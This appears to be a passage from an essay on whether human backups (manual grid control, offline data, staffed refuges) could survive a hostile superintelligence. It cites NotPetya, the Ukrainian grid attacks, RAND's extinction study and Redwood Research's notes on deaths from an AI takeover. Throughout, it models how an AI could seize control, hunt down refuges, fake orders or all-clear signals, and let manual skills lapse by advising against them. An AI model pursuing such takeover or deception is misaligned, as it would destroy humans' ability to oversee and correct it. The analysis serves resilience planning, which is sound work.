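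Maersk's recovery from NotPetya depended partly on luck. The company kept the directory that controlled access to its network on about 150 servers, which copied changes to each other. This protected the directory if one server broke, but NotPetya wiped all the servers it could reach. The journalist Andy Greenberg, who interviewed Maersk staff, reports that one copy survived in Ghana because a power cut had taken the server offline before the attack. The connection there was too slow to send the data, so an employee flew to Nigeria with the hard drive and handed it to a colleague, who took it to England.

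All these organisations had outside help. Hydro and Maersk could buy new computers, hire specialists and telephone people whose systems still worked, and the Ukrainian technicians could refuel their vans. Maersk's ten days is a real figure for s, but it comes from one company at a time when most others were still operating. After a global attack, every company would want the same computers and specialists at once.

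### Skills that people lose and learn again

The Ukrainian technicians already knew how to operate their substations by hand. A fully automated grid might have no one who can do this, because people tend to lose skills they don't use, even without an attack.

The US Navy lost one of its backups in this way. Sailors once worked out their position from the height of the sun and stars, using a sextant, an accurate clock and printed tables. Satellite navigation was far easier and more precise, and in 2006 the Navy ended its remaining training in the older method. It later worried that an enemy could jam or hack the satellite signals, so it brought the training back for ships' navigators in 2011, and the Naval Academy began teaching it to future officers again in 2015.

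The Navy could bring back celestial navigation fairly easily because the knowledge still existed. The US Merchant Marine Academy had never stopped teaching it, older officers remembered it, and the tables were still in print. The Navy also had years of peace in which to change its mind. Even so, it took five years to resume training navigators in it and nine to resume teaching it at the Naval Academy.

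Running a power grid by hand would be harder to relearn than navigating by the stars. A navigator can practise alone on a clear night and check the answer against a satellite receiver, but grid engineers have to practise together on equipment that millions of people are using. The equipment may also change. If a company replaces its hand-operated breakers with ones that only a computer can open, training won't restore the backup. People would therefore have to maintain both the manual equipment and the skill to use it, and pay for both during years when neither seemed necessary.

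### An opponent that attacks the backup

The human backups in these cases worked partly because nobody seriously tried to destroy them. NotPetya was an automatic program that could not detect that a server in Ghana had survived. The criminals who attacked Hydro wanted money and had no reason to target its retired employees.

The hackers who attacked Ukraine's power grid made recovery harder by damaging equipment at the substations, flooding the companies' telephone lines with calls, and remotely switching off some of their emergency power supplies. But they didn't stop the technicians' vans or follow them to the substations.

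In a later attack, in December 2016, hackers cut the power to part of Kyiv for about an hour. Joe Slowik of the security firm Dragos later argued that they had also tried to disable devices that protect the grid from dangerous currents. Engineers restoring the power by hand could then have damaged their own equipment without realising that the protection was gone. That part of the attack failed, apparently because of a programming mistake. If Slowik is right, human hackers have already thought of making manual recovery dangerous, and a superintelligence would surely think of it too.

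Hand-operated breakers with no network connection would make a backup harder for a hostile superintelligence to defeat, because the AI couldn't open them remotely. It would have to send a robot, drone or human accomplice to each one, and attacking 50 substations across a region in person is much harder than attacking them through one control room.

If the AI could get there, the backup would depend on how quickly people could repair the damage. Suppose that each working substation suffers f attacks a day on average and that each attack puts it out of action for m days. The share working at any time is then

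1 / (1 + fm).

If the AI only opened breakers, and crews took six hours to close them, even one attack a day would leave 80% of substations working. If each attack destroyed a transformer that took 30 days to replace, one attack a day would leave about 3% working. Replacing a large transformer can take a year or more. Manual skill is a good defence against interference that people can reverse, but recovering from destruction also requires spare parts, preferably stored in several places.

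Offline copies would need a similar change. Suppose each of Maersk's 150 servers had a 1% chance of being offline at any moment. The chance that at least one would escape an attack at a random time is 1 − 0.99^150, or about 78%. But an intelligent attacker could wait until they were all connected, reducing the chance to zero. The survival of a copy on a disc in a locked cupboard doesn't depend on the attacker's timing. The copy also has to date from before the AI could tamper with it, and people need a machine the AI has never controlled to read it on.

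Communications would be a particular weakness. The AI could overload a telephone exchange or, more subtly, ring a technician in the control-room manager's voice and give the wrong order. Paper codes like those described earlier could expose a false order, but they couldn't get a real one through if the radio was jammed. Crews would cope better if they had standing instructions for when they heard nothing, such as to keep their own hospital and waterworks supplied from a local power station without waiting for permission. This would be less efficient than running a connected national grid, but the AI couldn't stop every crew by silencing one control room.

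The people would be harder to protect. Hydro's retired employees were a useful reserve partly because they weren't in any emergency plan that an attacker could steal. A government could train many more people than it expected to need and keep some of their names off its computers. That might work against a rival with little information, but a guardian with access to tax records, phones and cameras could probably work out who they were. It could reach them more easily if it already controlled large numbers of robots or drones.

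A manual backup would probably survive an overwhelming AI with that kind of reach only until the AI made destroying it a priority. If the AI were damaged, hiding or short of machines, hundreds of separate sites with their own crews and spare parts could be very hard to disable. The AI would have to spend resources on each site, and physical attacks would make it easier to find.

A patient guardian might be able to eliminate human backups without an attack. It could keep advising officials against paying for manual controls until the last people who understood them had retired. Skills can lapse even without an enemy's encouragement, as when the Navy gave up the sextant. One precaution would be to keep training in manual control at an institution that has its own budget and teachers and doesn't take the guardian's advice on whether the skill is still worth teaching.

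## Whether survivors could recover

If people lost control of their cities and power stations, the refuge would be the last human backup. Its value would depend on whether the conflict ended in extinction, subjection or recovery. In subjection, some people survive, but the AI decides how they live and for how long. In recovery, survivors get free of the AI and rebuild.

Most people would presumably prefer subjection to death, so a refuge would still be worth something to those inside even if they ended up under the AI's control. But the AI could still kill them at any time. A refuge counts as a backup only if it can lead to recovery, and survivors might not recover even if they got rid of the AI. The scholarly review *Extinction of the human species* (2025) notes that existential risks include a collapse from which people never recover, as well as extinction and some dystopias.

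### How hard it would be to kill everyone

In May 2025 RAND published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, by Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon. They asked whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would try, and they didn't count a disaster that left survivors as extinction. They started from the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, and tried to disprove it. Vermeer describes the work in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* in Scientific American.

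Researchers have looked at nuclear war, pathogens and geoengineering as ways an AI might kill everyone. Nine countries hold more than 12,000 nuclear warheads, but even if an AI launched them all, some people would most likely survive the explosions, the fallout and the nuclear winter, because humans are so numerous and so widely spread.

A pandemic could come closer. If a pathogen killed 99.99% of eight billion people, the number left alive would be

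8,000,000,000 × 0.0001 = 800,000.

Vermeer thinks that a few thousand people could eventually revive the species, so this many survivors would be far more than enough. The team still judged pandemics a plausible extinction threat, because an AI might cause an even deadlier one. The AI's main difficulty would be communities that isolated themselves when they heard about the pandemic, since it would have to reach them in some other way.

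On geoengineering, the team concluded that ordinary climate change would leave some places habitable, if only near the poles. Greenhouse gases much more potent than carbon dioxide could make the whole planet uninhabitable, but an AI would have to get them produced on an industrial scale without international monitors noticing.

Vermeer calls all these schemes "immensely challenging to carry out", but his team could not rule extinction out. They concluded that an AI would fail unless it could do four things:

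- adopt extinction as an objective
- gain control of the physical systems that create the threat, such as missile launchers or chemical plants
- persuade people to help it, and hide what it was doing for long enough
- keep running without people, because killing the last survivors would take further work after society had begun to collapse.

Current AI seems well short of this. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reports that, according to the 2026 International AI Safety Report, today's systems can't cause humanity to lose control. A guardian AI, though, would be given much of what is on the list so that it could do its job.

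An AI probably would not need to aim for human extinction to cause it. That requirement fits deliberate schemes like the three that RAND studied, but Critch and Krueger's fragility argument concerns an AI that ruins the air or water while pursuing something else.

A refuge would be most useful in the pandemic, because the AI would have to overcome the refuge's isolation to infect the people inside. After a nuclear war it would help the people inside, but many others would survive without it. It would be nearly useless against the greenhouse gases, which stay in the atmosphere for hundreds or thousands of years.

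### An AI with no deadline

The Existential Risk Observatory, which tries to raise public awareness of such risks, thinks RAND asked the wrong question. Its reply, *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* (2025), argues that an AI would first take control, which requires far fewer deaths than extinction. The Netherlands surrendered in 1940 after German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam, or about 0.01% of the country's nine million inhabitants. RAND's hypothetical pathogen, by contrast, kills 99.99% of humanity. Once in control, the AI could kill everyone by any method and as slowly as it liked. A commenter defending the reply adds that there would be "no hurry", since the AI would have billions of years.

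The Rotterdam example overstates how easily a country can be made to surrender. A German army was already deep inside the Netherlands, whereas Britain did not surrender even though bombing killed more than 40,000 of its civilians in 1940 and 1941. The Netherlands later recovered because Allied armies drove the Germans out by 1945. People who surrendered to an AI might have no allies left to rescue them.

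The point about time is much stronger, and it changes what RAND's 800,000 survivors are worth. Suppose that an AI finds and destroys refuges at a yearly rate x, and that its control ends for some other reason at a yearly rate y. If a refuge has supplies for T years, the chance that it outlasts the AI is

y/(x + y) × (1 − e^(−(x + y)T)).

With invented yearly rates of 5% for the AI finding a refuge (x) and 1% for the AI ceasing to operate (y), a refuge with one year of supplies has about a 1% chance of outlasting the AI. Ten years of supplies raise this to about 7.5%, and a refuge that could feed itself indefinitely would have about a 17% chance. Hiding that self-sufficient refuge well enough to cut x to 1% would raise its chance to 50%. But if y is zero, no refuge outlasts the AI, however well it is hidden and stocked.

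Mowshowitz assumes something close to this when he dismisses survivors in bunkers because they could never recover while the AI controlled the future. Even 1% of humanity would be 80 million people, who might reasonably think their lives mattered, but he is right that their survival would not be recovery.

Subjection may in fact be a more likely result of an AI takeover than extinction. Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* guesses that if misaligned AIs seized effectively all power, there would be about a 25% chance of extinction within 300 years. If extinction didn't follow, about 35% of people would still die on average, so the expected share of deaths is

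0.25 + 0.75 × 0.35 ≈ 51%.

The reasoning is that sparing people would probably delay the AI's industrial growth by less than a month and use less than a billionth of the resources it could eventually reach, so even a faint preference for keeping people alive might be enough. The preference might be too weak to save the oceans, in which case the AI could keep people in a shelter. Either way, people would survive because of the AI's preferences and not because of any refuge. One commenter gave at most a 10 to 15% chance that an AI would care even a little. The post describes itself as "pretty low-effort notes", and nobody has evidence that could settle the matter.

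Redwood Research also suggests that a weaker AI might kill a larger share of people while taking over, because it would find it harder to win otherwise. Refuges make the most sense against this kind of AI, because it could be especially deadly at first but still leave survivors some chance of outlasting it.

### Hiding from something that is looking for you

The world already has places that would work as refuges. Beckstead mentions Switzerland, which reportedly has bunker space for its whole population, with food for four and a half months. American nuclear submarines carry crews of more than 100 and can stay underwater for over 90 days. More than 100 largely uncontacted peoples know how to live without modern infrastructure and would be very hard for most catastrophes to reach.

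Specially built refuges would add little to the people, food and skills already available. Beckstead thinks they might offer isolation, and might make coordination easier because people with the right skills and supplies would already be together. After a pandemic that killed 99.99% of people, a city of a million would have about 100 survivors, most of them strangers. A refuge could hold the same number of people who had trained together and could start work the next day.

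Unlike an asteroid, a hostile AI might search for survivors. Even if a refuge had protected people perfectly from the original attack, the AI could find and kill them later, so Beckstead's condition that the people inside survive would not be met. The search would also threaten his condition that they help civilisation recover, because farms, radio messages and journeys between settlements are all easy to notice.

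In one respect, though, an AI that hunts survivors strengthens the case for refuges. Beckstead doubts that people in a refuge would be essential to recovery, since so many others would probably survive elsewhere. But if an AI killed everyone it could find, the people in a refuge it had missed might be the only survivors.

An AI might have a good reason to look for survivors. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares argues that survivors could try to build a competing superintelligence, and that killing them would be easier than watching them well enough to prevent it. This seems more convincing for a large group with engineers and working computers than for a few families living by fishing. A refuge full of people trained to rebuild civilisation would be among the most threatening groups.

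Staying hidden is partly an engineering problem. *Isolated Refuges for Surviving Global Catastrophes* considers refuges that need nothing from the surface, with chemically synthesised food. Almost all the energy such a refuge uses becomes heat, which must be removed. The paper suggests using networks of pipes and building near running groundwater or in ice. This might keep the people inside from overheating, but an AI with good sensors could search for an unexplained warm spring or a patch of melting ice.

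Submarines may be better because navies already design them to hide from well-equipped enemies. *Aquatic refuges for surviving a global catastrophe* (2017) proposes using nuclear submarines, or vessels based on them, which could supply energy, oxygen, fresh water and perhaps food for years. They would eventually need a port and spare parts. A guardian that had helped run the navy might know where the submarines were.

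Having several refuges helps only if finding one doesn't reveal the others. If an AI had a 90% chance of finding each of ten refuges independently, there would be a 65% chance that at least one escaped (1 − 0.9^10). If a single government file listed all ten and the AI had a 90% chance of getting it, the chance that any escaped would be at most 10%. A guardian that had helped plan the refuges would already have the file. Small groups that built their own refuges and told nobody would be harder to find, though they would probably have less food and fewer skills.

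### When the AI is no longer in the way

An AI might kill the people who ran its power stations and chip factories before it could replace them, and so lose the support it needed. A refuge would then have to outlast the machines, a few of which might run for years on solar panels. According to Beckstead, shelters generally hold no more than about a year of food, although one company advertises shelters that can protect people for up to five years. A refuge for this case should be able to produce its own food for a decade or more, and its people should be ready to go out and destroy any machines still running.

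Another AI might destroy the hostile superintelligence. If the winner were loyal to humans, it could do much of the rebuilding itself, and the refuge would only have had to keep people alive until then. If the winner were also hostile, the survivors would be no better off. The refuge would matter most if the two AIs destroyed each other. It would need to be far from data centres, power stations and anything else they might fight over, and to have tools and manuals that didn't depend on either AI's systems.

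An AI could also stop attacking because it had finished its task, had broken down, or had never had a goal beyond the attack. Survivors would then be in much the same position as after a natural disaster. A post on the blog of the charity evaluator GiveWell (2015) guesses that civilisation would be significantly more likely than not to recover from a global catastrophe in general, but calls the odds highly uncertain. The refuge would have to last until the outside world was safe, which might take a year or two after a pandemic and much longer if the AI had poisoned the land.

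The people inside would also have to work out whether the AI had really stopped hunting for survivors, since it could go quiet or broadcast a false all-clear to draw them out. They could listen to the radio without transmitting, and send out a few volunteers who didn't know where any other refuge was. Waiting longer would be safer only while the food lasted, so people in a refuge with large reserves could wait for much stronger evidence that the AI had stopped.

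The remaining possibility is that the AI keeps running but is indifferent to remote groups. AISafety.info's *Wouldn't AI takeover leave survivors?* reports an argument from forecasters that an AI might not bother to kill people in remote and harsh places, because they would pose no threat. It adds that this might hold only until they started rebuilding civilisation, for example by building a chip factory. The AI's indifference would then let people survive but recover only partly, unless it left the Earth or remained indifferent to an industrial society.

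Even an indifferent AI could kill the survivors by accident. AISafety.info expects a superintelligence in control of the world to keep doubling its industry until waste heat or construction made the planet uninhabitable. People use energy at a rate of about 20 terawatts, and the Earth absorbs about 120,000 terawatts of sunlight. Suppose an AI started at the human level and doubled its energy use every year, with power from fusion or collectors in space. After roughly 13 years, it would be releasing heat faster than the Earth absorbs it from the sun. It might hit some other limit first, or move its industry off the planet. If it did neither, a remote valley would not protect the survivors, who would need a sealed refuge that could cool itself as the planet kept getting hotter.

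### Starting again with very few people

Survivors who were rid of the AI would still have to rebuild. The economist Robin Hanson, whom Beckstead quotes, thinks a refuge housing as few as 100 people would significantly improve humanity's chances in a range of catastrophes. But 100 people can't support an industrial society, and perhaps not even a farming one. They might have to start by hunting and gathering, farm once there were enough of them, and return to industry much later. Hanson therefore suggests stocking a refuge with real hunter-gatherers and subsistence farmers, along with the tools they use.

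Beckstead replies that people who know how to live off the land would probably survive outside the refuge anyway. That is reasonable for a pandemic or a war, but less so for an AI that had searched the whole planet. He also points out that they might never rebuild an advanced civilisation, since some historians think modern industry depended on an unusual set of cultural practices.

Recovery time depends heavily on the number of survivors. A population growing at 1% a year doubles about every 70 years, so 100 people would need about 900 years to reach the 800,000 whom RAND's pathogen would leave alive. Hanson warns that a tiny group would find most books of little practical use. Instructions for rebuilding a generator might help 800,000 people within a few years, because some of them would be engineers and they would have plenty of broken generators to repair. For a group of 100, the offline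 library would have to start with growing food and treating wounds, and their descendants would have to keep copying the chapters on generators for centuries before anyone could use them.
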